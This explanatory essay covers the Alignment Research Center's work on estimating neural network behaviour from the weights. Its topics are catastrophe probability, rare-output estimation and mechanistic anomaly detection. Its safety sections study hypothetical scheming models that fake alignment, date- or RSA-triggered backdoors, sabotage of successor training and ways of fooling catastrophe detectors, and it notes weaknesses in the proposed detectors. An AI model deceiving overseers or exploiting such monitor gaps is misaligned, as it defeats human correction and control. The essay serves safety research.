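# Computing a neural network's performance from its weights: the case for safety and the difficulty of small networks

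## What a mechanistic estimate of performance is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs on a set of examples are good enough. People usually measure the finished network's performance by running it on many inputs and averaging the results. A small group of researchers want to calculate that average from the numbers inside the network instead, without using the results on tested inputs to infer the results on untested ones. They call this a mechanistic estimate. Most of them work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on keeping future AI systems in line with human interests.

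Nobody can yet make a mechanistic estimate of performance for a network of practical importance. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 as an example. He can give the model randomly generated math problems and measure what share it solves, but neither he nor anyone else can predict that share by analyzing how the model works.

### Weights, activations and three kinds of network

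The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, or parameters. Running the network leaves the weights fixed and computes new numbers from the input, called activations, one layer at a time. A typical layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a table of weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to each result. Without a non-linear function, the layers together would reduce to a single multiplication. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

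The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the plainest design. With two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output, it computes

W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)),

where x is the list of input numbers and each W is a table of weights. A recurrent network works through a sequence one item at a time, with the same weights at every step: it holds a list of activations h, and when the item xₜ comes in it replaces h with ReLU(Wh + uxₜ), where W and u are weights. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes the items of a sequence side by side, and its attention layers compute how much each position should draw on the others.

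### Expected loss, and estimating it by sampling

The loss measures how bad a network's output is on one input. Expected loss is the average loss over a stated distribution of inputs D, written E[loss(x)] for x drawn from D. Expected accuracy is the same average with the loss replaced by a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both depend on the distribution, so a network has no single performance figure. A chess network, for example, could have a low expected loss over positions from master games and a high one over positions with the pieces scattered at random. Nobody can write down the distribution of things people type into a chatbot, but in some domains researchers can write D down exactly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical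 environments.

Computing the exact average over every possible input is almost always infeasible, so people estimate it by drawing N inputs at random from D, running the network on each, and averaging the scores. The mean squared error of this estimate (the average squared gap between the estimate and the true average) equals the variance of the score on a single input divided by N.

Suppose a network answers 90% of questions correctly. The score on one question is 1 or 0, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With 100 random questions, the mean squared error is 0.0009, so the estimate will typically miss by the square root of that, 0.03, or three percentage points. With 10,000 questions, it will typically miss by 0.3 points, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs. But the formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or the network's complexity, which makes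 sampling hard to beat. Training also uses sampling, since at each step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, the computer estimates the loss on a small random batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly.

### Deducing the average from the weights

For a small enough network, we can easily calculate the average output from the weights, without running the network on any inputs. Take a network with two inputs and a single ReLU, whose output is ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), and let the inputs be independent draws from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, here with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average ReLU of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ, so the network's average output is about 1.995. An estimate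 from 100 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.29, or 15% of the answer.

Wu and colleagues compare the choice to a definite integral, which one can approximate by evaluating the function at random points but would rather solve in closed form. They note that a closed form usually does not exist. After the first layer of a larger network, the activations are no longer Gaussian and depend on one another in complicated ways, so computing the expected loss exactly is typically intractable. One can instead approximate the distribution of activations at one layer with a manageable summary, use the weights to work out the summary for the next layer, and repeat this until the output.

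A mechanistic estimate is a best guess deduced from the structure of the network. It is generally neither exact nor proven, and it can be bad. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announces a collection of small trained networks, gives the example of a network that must choose one of ten numbers. Before any analysis, one might put its accuracy at 10%, which ARC counts as a very crude mechanistic estimate. ARC grades estimates with two measures. The first compares their error with that of sampling, given the same amount of compute. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always match sampling on this measure. The second, surprise accounting, adds up in bits how much about the network's performance remains surprising.

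### A hundred inputs that all give 1

The difference between the two kinds of estimate is clearest when they disagree, as in an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Let M be a function that takes n bits and returns a number, so that it has 2ⁿ possible inputs. Suppose a rough calculation from the structure of M suggests that its average output is 0, and reveals nothing else about M. M is then run on 100 inputs and returns 1 for all of them.

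A sampler estimates the average at 1, assuming that the hundred inputs are representative. The mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ. It counts the hundred known inputs as 1 and keeps the structural calculation's estimate of 0 for the other 2ⁿ − 100, because nothing in the structure of M gives a reason to change it. For n = 20, the result is about 0.0001.

This seems unreasonable, because a run of a hundred 1s is strong evidence that something makes M return 1. If M returned +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, such a run would have a probability of about one in 10³⁰. ARC doesn't dispute this, but argues that sampling lets us infer only that a reason exists, not what it is. If M really does return 1 everywhere, ARC believes that there is a short explanation for this, and the estimator may answer 1 only if it is given that explanation.

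The example makes a poor case for mechanistic estimation, because if M is constant, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. But it does establish that a researcher may use test runs to discover that an explanation is missing something, not as a substitute for the missing part. The approach therefore depends heavily on the belief that the missing part exists and that somebody can find it.

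### What counts as mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *Competing with sampling* contrasts deductive with inductive reasoning and offers the rule of thumb that an algorithm is deductive if it avoids random sampling, though it notes that this is not entirely correct. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), one researcher's account of the agenda, gives a fuller working rule, which is to never assume that any object's unobserved behavior resembles its observed behavior.

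The rule forbids inferring a low average loss from a low loss on 100 random inputs. Its last three words extend it to sampling inside the network. If a neuron in layer 6 and a neuron in layer 8 rise and fall together on 100 samples, a researcher may not assume that they do so in general, even if the samples come from a mechanistically calculated description of layer 4. The same applies to anything else derived from the network and then tested on 100 cases. Otherwise a researcher could follow the wording of the rule and still rely on sampling at a less visible step.

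A mechanistic estimator may use randomness and may run the function. The same text illustrates this with a problem from number theory, which is whether more of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 for even and −1 for odd, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we pick 1,000 numbers at random and find 520 even and 480 odd, a total of +40. A sampler assumes the remaining numbers have about the same average as the sample, so it divides by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. The mechanistic estimator presumes that the two cases are equally common and that the score of one number is no evidence about the score of another. It therefore counts the remaining numbers as averaging zero, divides the same 40 by 2³⁰, and estimates about 0.00000004.

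Here the mechanistic answer is far better, because the true average is very close to zero. But it presumes that even and odd balance out in the long run and that the scores are independent of one another. Mathematicians have proved the first but not the second, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture. If the scores turned out not to be independent, ARC would expect some argument to show why, and one could then give the estimator that argument as a correction.

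ARC makes one exception to the rule and accepts sampling for facts about the world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. No study of the network's weights will reveal these facts. The justification is that training has pushed the weights hard towards looking good to the network's developers, and possibly towards fooling them, while nothing has shaped the world in this way.

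The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" perhaps doesn't matter much in practice, since ARC's researchers say their opinions on what qualifies are firm enough to guide the work. It matters more for the theory. Without the word "mechanistic", the matching sampling principle would be trivially true, because sampling performs as well as itself. It is also hard for an outsider to refute a conjecture whose key term is undefined.

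### An explanation for an algorithm to use

Because of their name, mechanistic estimates can be confused with mechanistic interpretability, a much larger field. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind what neural networks can do. Most work in the field aims to give people this understanding, so researchers look for neurons, or combinations of neurons, that correspond to something a person can name.

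In 2023 researchers found that combinations of neurons matched concepts better than single neurons did. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts how the labels for these combinations later proved unreliable. A combination that seemed to stand for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, has more recently revived the case for single neurons. He examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The article also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it will be hard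 to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that responds to pointed objects, for example, might do something quite different when it fires together with one for socks.

ARC expects trained networks to contain mathematical structure too complex for anyone to understand, so it doesn't require that humans be able to understand an explanation of a network. It imagines an explanation written in a formal language, possibly as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm takes this explanation and the weights as input and produces a number. *AlgZoo* therefore describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

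Judging an explanation by the accuracy estimate it produces is a clear test, because the estimate can be compared with the network's true accuracy. People can argue for a long time about whether "pointy objects" is a good account of a neuron. A partial account of a network, however illuminating, cannot pass the test until somebody turns it into a number. The drawback of this kind of explanation is that nobody can check it by reading it.

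### ARC and its changing vocabulary

According to the EA Forum's entry *Alignment Research Center*, Christiano founded ARC in 2021 after leading research on language model alignment at OpenAI. The evaluation group METR, now independent, began as an ARC project called ARC Evals. ARC's staff list has five full-time researchers, including Christiano, who returned in 2026 as executive director.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) described the idea earlier under the name "heuristic arguments", and modeled it on reasoning in number theory. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can rigorously calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if we presume the two events are independent, the probability is about 1/(ln N)². We correct this estimate when we find a connection between the events. For example, if x is an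 odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. With all the known corrections, the estimate rises by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the presumption fails completely, since one of the two must be even.

The paper distinguished this kind of reasoning from both running simulations and proof. A proof checker gives no verdict on a claim until it receives a valid proof or disproof. The "heuristic estimator" that Christiano and his coauthors wanted would always return a best guess and revise it as it received more arguments. They listed six properties that such an estimator should have, but knew of no estimator that had all six.

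Other names followed. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, called the activity "deductive estimation". Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024) used "heuristic explanation", while *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (October 2024) kept the older "heuristic estimator". By the end of 2025 the word was "mechanistic". A footnote in *AlgZoo* describes "mechanistic estimate" as essentially a synonym for the earlier terms, except that it refers more naturally to the resulting number than to the reasoning behind it.

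## The argument from predicted performance to safety

Developers can already measure a network's average performance cheaply by sampling, so a second route to the same number would do little for safety. ARC wants one because it might also lead to numbers that sampling can't reach, above all the probability that a network will do something catastrophic. The argument has four premises:

1. Expected loss is an average over inputs, and so is the probability of a catastrophe.
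2. Training selected the weights for their low loss, so a full explanation of the low loss will capture the structure that the network has learned.
3. With this explanation, an estimator can answer other questions about the network, including how often it will cause a catastrophe.
4. Developers can then train the network to bring the estimated probability of catastrophe down.

### Catastrophe as an average

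The first premise needs a catastrophe detector, a function C that returns 1 if a network's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Let M be the network and D the distribution of its inputs x. The average of a score that is always 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1, so the probability of a catastrophe is

E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D.

M followed by C is a larger function, so estimating its average output is the same kind of task as estimating an expected loss.

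The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* suggests building C from several copies of a model such as GPT-5 that would together investigate whether M is doing anything suspicious. This might take much longer than M takes to produce its output, so a company couldn't practically run C on every output once M is in use, but it could still use C in training. ARC describes a simple scheme in which two optimizations work against each other. One adjusts D to maximize E[C(M(x))], which amounts to looking for the kinds of situation in which M is most dangerous. The other adjusts M's weights to minimize the same average.

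In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for an input that makes the model misbehave and then train on it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) instead proposes estimating the total probability of all such inputs, which might be possible without finding any of them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates the need for this with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, ordinary test inputs would not trigger the misbehavior, so sampling would estimate its probability as zero. But the mechanism that checks the date is already in the weights, so analyzing them could in principle find it.

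ARC admits two flaws in its scheme. First, sampling is far too slow to estimate E[C(M(x))] when catastrophes are rare, so ARC hopes to use mechanistic estimates instead. Second, if M is more capable than C, it may produce catastrophic outputs that C labels as safe. ARC hopes to solve this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would use the same explanations as the mechanistic estimates.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

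ARC gives a simple example of how knowledge of structure could reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an analysis of C shows that it returns 1 only if M's output meets three conditions, and an analysis of M and D shows that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then the product of the three conditions' probabilities. If each is one in a million, the product is 10⁻¹⁸. Each condition occurs about once in a million samples, so ARC estimates that about 3 million samples are enough to calculate the product. Seeing all three conditions occur together would take about 10¹⁸ samples. At a billion samples a second, 3 million samples would take three thousandths of a second, and 10¹⁸ would take 32 years.

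The sample counts are only rough. A million samples will miss a one-in-a-million condition about 37% of the time, and if any of the three estimates is zero, so is their product. With 100 million samples for each condition, the product would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and this would still take a tiny fraction of the computation that direct sampling needs. ARC adds that understanding the three conditions might reduce the computation further.

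The estimate needs so few samples only because it assumes the conditions are independent, and the samples can't establish that. Suppose the other two conditions hold in one out of every 10,000 cases where the first does. The true probability is then 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times the estimate, but 3 million samples would almost certainly show no sign of the connection. Independence therefore has to be established from the structure of M, C and D. ARC calls the example simplistic and expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated.

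### The pipeline

Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center described in 2026 how the pieces would fit into a training run. A monitoring process detects new structure as it enters the weights and converts it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator combines the advice with a description of the relevant inputs and estimates a quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability of a coup, or the probability that the network sabotages the training of a newer model that then carries out a coup. The developers then optimize the network against the estimate. They can do this before the network misbehaves, because the estimate doesn't depend on having seen a catastrophe.

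Any fact that the network learns would also go into the advice. Suppose a network discovers that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but ruins the ozone layer, and no human knows about the second effect. Human judges would see nothing wrong with a plan to manufacture the chemical, but an estimator whose advice included this effect could count the plan as a catastrophe. Winer thinks it would be infeasible to extract all such facts from the finished weights, which is why the pipeline monitors the training. If this took as much computation as the training, the total computation would double. ARC considers that a small increase for the benefit.

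Apart from estimators for some simple kinds of network, little of the pipeline exists. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that it has spent very little time on real-world inputs. He thinks the most neglected part is deciding what to align the network to. The pipeline needs a mathematically well-defined function that scores outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are, but no concise set of rules captures morality. The approach he finds most plausible is an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world, and defers to their later judgment on hard questions. But users could judge such an AI favorably either because it improved the world or because it influenced them, and the function has to distinguish these cases.

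### Choosing the inputs

The probability in the first premise is undefined until we specify D. ARC suggests specifying it with a generative model, a network that turns random noise into realistic inputs such as pictures of animals. If we treat the generative model as the first part of M, the input to the combined function is pure noise, whose distribution we know exactly. But the generative model is a network trained on real data, so the estimator needs an explanation of it as well.

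Since ARC accepts sampling for facts about the world, the estimator may also learn about D from samples. In Winer's simplest case, the inputs come from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. We can estimate the mean from T samples and then calculate the network's average output from the weights. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as with ordinary sampling, but is smaller by a constant factor. This works well for typical inputs, but a catastrophe may depend on very rare ones. We learn little about those from a few thousand samples, so the estimate will mostly reflect the shape we assumed for the distribution.

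ARC recommends three essays on the obstacles in its plans by David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts and the three are independent, the probability of a prompt having all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. If the three properties always came together, the probability would be 25 million times higher. Any such correlation comes from the people writing the prompts, so analyzing the model's weights may not reveal it.

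ARC holds that an estimate only has to reflect what the model "knows". If the weights encode a link between unkindness and untruth, the explanation should include it, and if they don't, the model can't exploit the link either. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a scheming model, meaning one that pretends to be aligned while it waits for a chance to seize power. It's less useful to a company that wants to predict how often its chatbot will respond angrily, since the chatbot probably doesn't "know" this. He also reports that after a year of trying, he still couldn't explain what ARC means by "know".

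### What an explanation of the loss leaves out

The second premise is most convincing for a scheming model, which behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will help it gain power later. The planning causes the good behavior, which in turn causes the low loss. An explanation of the low loss that says only that the model behaves well when asked is therefore incomplete, because it omits the planning and restates what we wanted to explain.

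An explanation can predict a network's expected loss accurately without being "complete". Suppose two networks are identical except that one has an additional mechanism, which affects one training input in a billion. Their expected losses differ by at most a billionth of the greatest possible loss on a single input. An explanation that omits the mechanism can therefore predict the expected loss almost as accurately as one that includes it, whether the mechanism stores a harmless piece of trivia or is the one that checks whether the year is 2032.

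In Matolcsi's version of this worry, a search for explanations has limited computing power and might use it all on other things before it reaches the deception. ARC has since dropped its plan to choose which behaviors to explain, and now wants a single explanation of all the structure that the network has learned, built up over the course of training. If this worked, it would remove the gap, because the extra mechanism is part of what the network learned. But the second premise would then require much more than the phrase "an explanation of the loss" suggests, and an accurate estimate of the expected loss would be weak evidence that anyone had found such a complete explanation.

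### Small errors and rare events

Suppose a mechanistic estimate puts a network's accuracy at 99.9%, with an error of at most 0.1 percentage points. Even with an estimate this precise, we would learn nothing about an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, which is a million times smaller than the error. If people used the network a billion times a day, the event would happen about once a day.

Estimating E[C(M(x))] directly doesn't solve this if the estimator is only as accurate as sampling. Let p be the true probability of catastrophe. Sampling with N inputs has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. An estimator that ignores the network and always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever N is less than about 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, returning zero is more accurate than sampling until the sampler has used about a billion inputs, so an estimator could match sampling on this measure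 and still be useless for warning of a catastrophe.

ARC treats matching sampling as a minimum that an estimator should meet on every network, including those with no structure to exploit. It hopes that an estimator that meets this minimum will substantially outperform sampling on structured networks, and trained networks have a great deal of structure. The example with three conditions shows what such an advantage could look like. Extending the argument to rare catastrophes therefore depends on this hope, which a proof of the matching sampling principle would not by itself confirm.

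### Random questions and chosen ones

The principle also covers only average accuracy over random questions about a network. ARC had to limit it this way because a question might contain an arbitrary computer program, and an estimator could not reasonably be expected to handle the worst possible program without advice about it.

Average accuracy over a million questions can be excellent even if one answer is badly wrong. We don't pick the question "how often will this network attempt a coup?" at random, so high average accuracy gives us no particular reason to think this answer is right.

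ARC replies that a very specific question may need extra advice. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find one explanation of about the same size that is good enough for typical questions. A question that takes n bits to specify may then need another n bits of advice, which is a small addition if n is small. But asking how often C returns 1 requires defining C, and if C consists of copies of a large language model, the definition may be as large as M itself. Some algorithm must also find the extra advice.

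The adversarial training scheme makes this worse. *Competing with sampling* expects the estimator to do well "so long as those questions are not adversarially selected", but the scheme in the same text has an optimizer select D to make M look as dangerous as possible. ARC could answer that the search for D is a kind of training, and that a monitoring process could follow it and produce advice about D as well. That would fit ARC's belief that explanations can keep pace with whatever process creates the structure. Nobody has shown how to produce advice this way for a trained network, let alone for one whose inputs an adversary is changing at the same time.

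### Training against the estimate

A fairly good estimate may become inaccurate once developers train against it. If the estimator overlooks one kind of catastrophe, training M to lower the estimate can make M more likely to cause that kind and leave it just as dangerous. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimize for it. Winer's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate under this training.

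Matolcsi raises this problem too, and doubts that the other half of the scheme will work. The optimizer that adjusts D must describe a complicated distribution in which every input is realistic, and must predict that M would misbehave on some of those inputs without being able to identify one. He still thinks that researchers could get useful results from this kind of training with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. The estimate needn't be a believable probability for that purpose, as long as lowering it makes M safer.

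One of Christiano's old examples shows how even a perfect estimate could fail. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, and nobody has publicly factored it. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the correct factors, which it can easily check by multiplying them, and then attempts a coup. The developers don't know the factors, so they can't include them in the training inputs, and a random prime of the right size has less than a 10⁻³⁰⁰ chance of being one of them. The estimator might correctly give a probability of catastrophe of this order, which is far too small to influence training, but the model would still attempt a coup if somebody later factored RSA-2048 and it saw the factors.

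ARC takes this case seriously, though a critic might call it contrived, because its stated method is to be dissatisfied with any algorithm for which it can see a plausible way to fail. *Competing with sampling* accepts that D must be flexible enough to include distributions from which nobody can feasibly draw a sample. "Prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" describes such a distribution precisely, even though nobody can write down one of the prompts. A sampler cannot use this description, but a mechanistic estimator might in principle compute an estimate from it. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out solution.

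### Safe for the usual reason

This argument assumes that C detects a catastrophe when it examines one. ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection for the case where M can cause a catastrophe that C misses. The method is meant to flag an input on which M's output looks good for a different reason than usual.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a network predicts what they will show. In a set of trusted examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. An algorithm finds an explanation for the network's predictions on these examples, which might be that the same arrangement of atoms keeps reflecting light in the same way. Suppose a robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The network predicts the same picture as before, but this is an anomaly because the atoms have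 changed and the explanation no longer applies. The method checks whether the network handles an input in an unusual way, while an ordinary outlier detector checks whether the input itself looks unusual.

Number theory has a simple example of two mechanisms that lead to the same output. A quick test for whether n is prime checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Primes pass for every whole number x. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every x, by a kind of coincidence. A slightly more careful test can tell 561 from a prime. ARC hopes that, similarly, an efficient test could distinguish any two mechanisms that lead to the same output in a neural network.

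An anomaly detector would fit easily into the training scheme. Let A(x) be 1 if C labels M's output on x as safe for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. Training would then minimize

E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}],

so that M is penalized whenever C detects a catastrophe and also whenever C is satisfied for the wrong reason. This requires a C that M can't fool by accident, only by deliberately working out how, since deliberate deception is what should show up as a different mechanism.

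### False alarms

The main objection is that many good outcomes also happen for unusual reasons. Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, supposes that a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to lift the diamond. The AI guarding it builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place. The trusted examples contained no nanobots, and he doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this defense and exclude tampering with the cameras. He suspects that even a robber with a new type of drill might cause a false alarm. His former colleagues agreed that false alarms would occur but expected them only in more outlandish situations. Matolcsi admits that it's hard to say who is right because the algorithm doesn't exist.

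ARC often avoids the question of what counts as unusual by studying an easier problem, which it calls safe distillation. A slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U perform the same task, and an anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give. The detector has to catch these cases in about the time U takes, without running T. This definition is clear, but Matolcsi can't see how to use it. In his extreme example, U is a strong chess network and T is the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by searching every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but it's hard to imagine which activations in U would correspond to which parts of that enormous search. Without such a correspondence, we have no obvious way to explain why the moves match or to detect when U plays badly on purpose.

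ARC's proposed answer to false alarms in the general problem relies on sensor tampering being fragile. If an AI honestly guards the diamond and we remove half of its actions, the robber may succeed, but then all the cameras will show an empty vault. If the AI has instead tampered with two cameras, removing half of its actions may leave one showing a diamond and the other an empty vault. We could therefore use a predictive model to estimate what would happen if the AI took only some of its actions, and treat contradictory pictures as a sign of tampering.

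Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several ways it could fail. The number of possible subsets doubles with every action, though an efficient search might get around that. If the AI hired people to tamper with all the cameras, removing the order to hire them would leave a coherent picture. ARC would respond by deleting parts of the explanation rather than physical actions, for example the step in which the hired people reach the second camera. But an explanation of honest guarding also contains steps such as "gravity is constant", and he doesn't know what the cameras should show if we delete that step. An honest AI can also fail the test. If a robber tries to tamper with every camera and the AI defends them all, removing half of its actions leaves half of the cameras undefended and produces the same contradictions. ARC acknowledges this last weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi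 wrote.

### Missed betrayals

False alarms might be tolerable if the detector reliably caught the cases that matter. ARC hopes it would catch a scheming model at the moment of betrayal, so that the developers could block the action, shut the model down and retrain it on that case. In ARC's example, a network predicts videos accurately during training because it expects accuracy to keep it in use, but later gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. During training, its predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. During the betrayal, its predictions depend on what would help the rebellion. On this account, the two cases involve different mechanisms, even if the same parts of the network are active in both.

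Matolcsi argues instead that a scheming model always does whatever will help it gain power, so it turns on its developers for its usual reason. A narrow definition of that reason will flag the betrayal along with many harmless novelties, while a broad one may miss it. The model may also have carried out small acts of subversion in training that nobody noticed, in which case betrayal is part of the normal pattern. ARC's account could still be right, because a mechanism is more specific than a motive. But the proposal doesn't explain what makes two mechanisms different, which is needed to settle the matter.

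Some researchers have tried to make progress without a full theory. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on the internal features of language models to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none did so across all the models and tasks. The researchers think such detectors may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detection and evaluation methods. On the theoretical side, *MAD Agenda*, a blog post from outside ARC, proposes a definition of the problem and some mathematical conjectures.

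Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He can't say even roughly how it would work, and he doesn't think his colleagues at ARC can either, although many of them remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to understand why networks get a low loss. Until someone takes it up again, the plan has no way to handle a model that can fool its catastrophe detector, and the case for safety depends on estimating the probability of catastrophes that the detector can recognize.

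## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Suppose developers run a network on 10,000 random inputs and the catastrophe detector never returns 1. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the developers can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0003. In general, if an event doesn't happen in N independent samples, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

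This isn't very reassuring if people use the network a million times a day, since the bound allows up to 300 catastrophes a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion clean runs. The developers also learn almost nothing from the clean record about how small p is. They had a 90% chance of getting a clean record if p is one in 100,000, and were almost certain to get one if p is one in a trillion. ARC calls estimating such probabilities "low probability estimation".

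### The task

To check their estimates of a rare event's probability, Wu and Hilton needed to know the true probability, so they chose language models small enough to run billions of times. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers. These models read a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. In the experiment, they always output the token with the highest logit. The "catastrophe" was a model outputting one particular token, and the task was to estimate how often this would happen on random inputs.

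The inputs came from eight distributions and were between 21 and 34 tokens long. One distribution produced hexadecimal strings, and others produced English words, Spanish words, Python code ending in a colon, or capital letters after "He screamed:". Wu and Hilton drew the tokens independently of one another, so the text was mostly nonsense, but the probability of any input was easy to calculate. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and finalized them before trying the other four, where the results were much the same.

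They estimated the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Even this much sampling leaves some noise, since a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times.

Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. If a token never appears in that many runs, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ on its probability. Every target token was rarer than that, so ordinary sampling could hardly distinguish between them.

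### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, we run the model on inputs drawn from a new distribution in which the rare output is more frequent. To correct for the change, we count each occurrence of the output as the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one, and count all other inputs as 0. The average over all the inputs drawn is an unbiased estimate of the original probability, as long as the new distribution can produce every input that leads to the output.

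For example, suppose a model outputs "tree" only if the input begins with two particular tokens, each of which has a probability of one in 10,000. The probability of "tree" is then 10⁻⁸. If we raise the probability of each token to one in ten, the model will output "tree" about once in 100 runs, and we weight each occurrence by (10⁻⁴/10⁻¹)², or 10⁻⁶. The average is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, which equals the true probability, and an estimate from 65,536 runs would typically be within about 4% of it.

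The hard part is choosing the new distribution. If it concentrates on a few of the inputs that produce the output and rarely samples the rest, the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally it will be far too high, when one of the rarely sampled inputs is drawn and has an enormous weight.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing the distribution to sample from. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the probability of each token separately. It uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would raise the target's logit, to give more probability to the tokens most likely to raise it. It repeats this for 256 rounds of 256 inputs and averages the estimates. Because it treats the positions in the input as independent, it can't use patterns such as the last two tokens being the same.

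Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can use such patterns, because it favors whole inputs that give the target a high logit. It takes a random walk through the possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, and then reweights the inputs it visited. Wu and Hilton adapted the rule for proposing replacements from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that jailbreak chatbots.

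### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation, the other family of methods, runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records its activations or logits. It then fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how much of the distribution lies in the region where the model would output the target. It therefore doesn't need to find an input that produces the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference, the simplest version, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit. Suppose the average shortfall is 12 and the standard deviation is 2. The target's logit is highest when the shortfall is zero, which is six standard deviations below average and has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ under a Gaussian. The experiment used a slightly different formula with fitted constants. The estimate can be wrong because the extremes of a distribution may not follow the shape of its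 middle, and Hilton reports that a Gaussian didn't capture the tails of the logits well.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) drops the Gaussian assumption. It takes the activations just before the model computes its logits and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. Part a lies along a single direction, chosen because moving along it produces the target token with roughly the smallest change to the activations. Part b is the rest. QLD then combines every a with every b, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 real sets of activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic sets that would produce the target. Sorting the values of a allows these sets to be counted without checking every pair.

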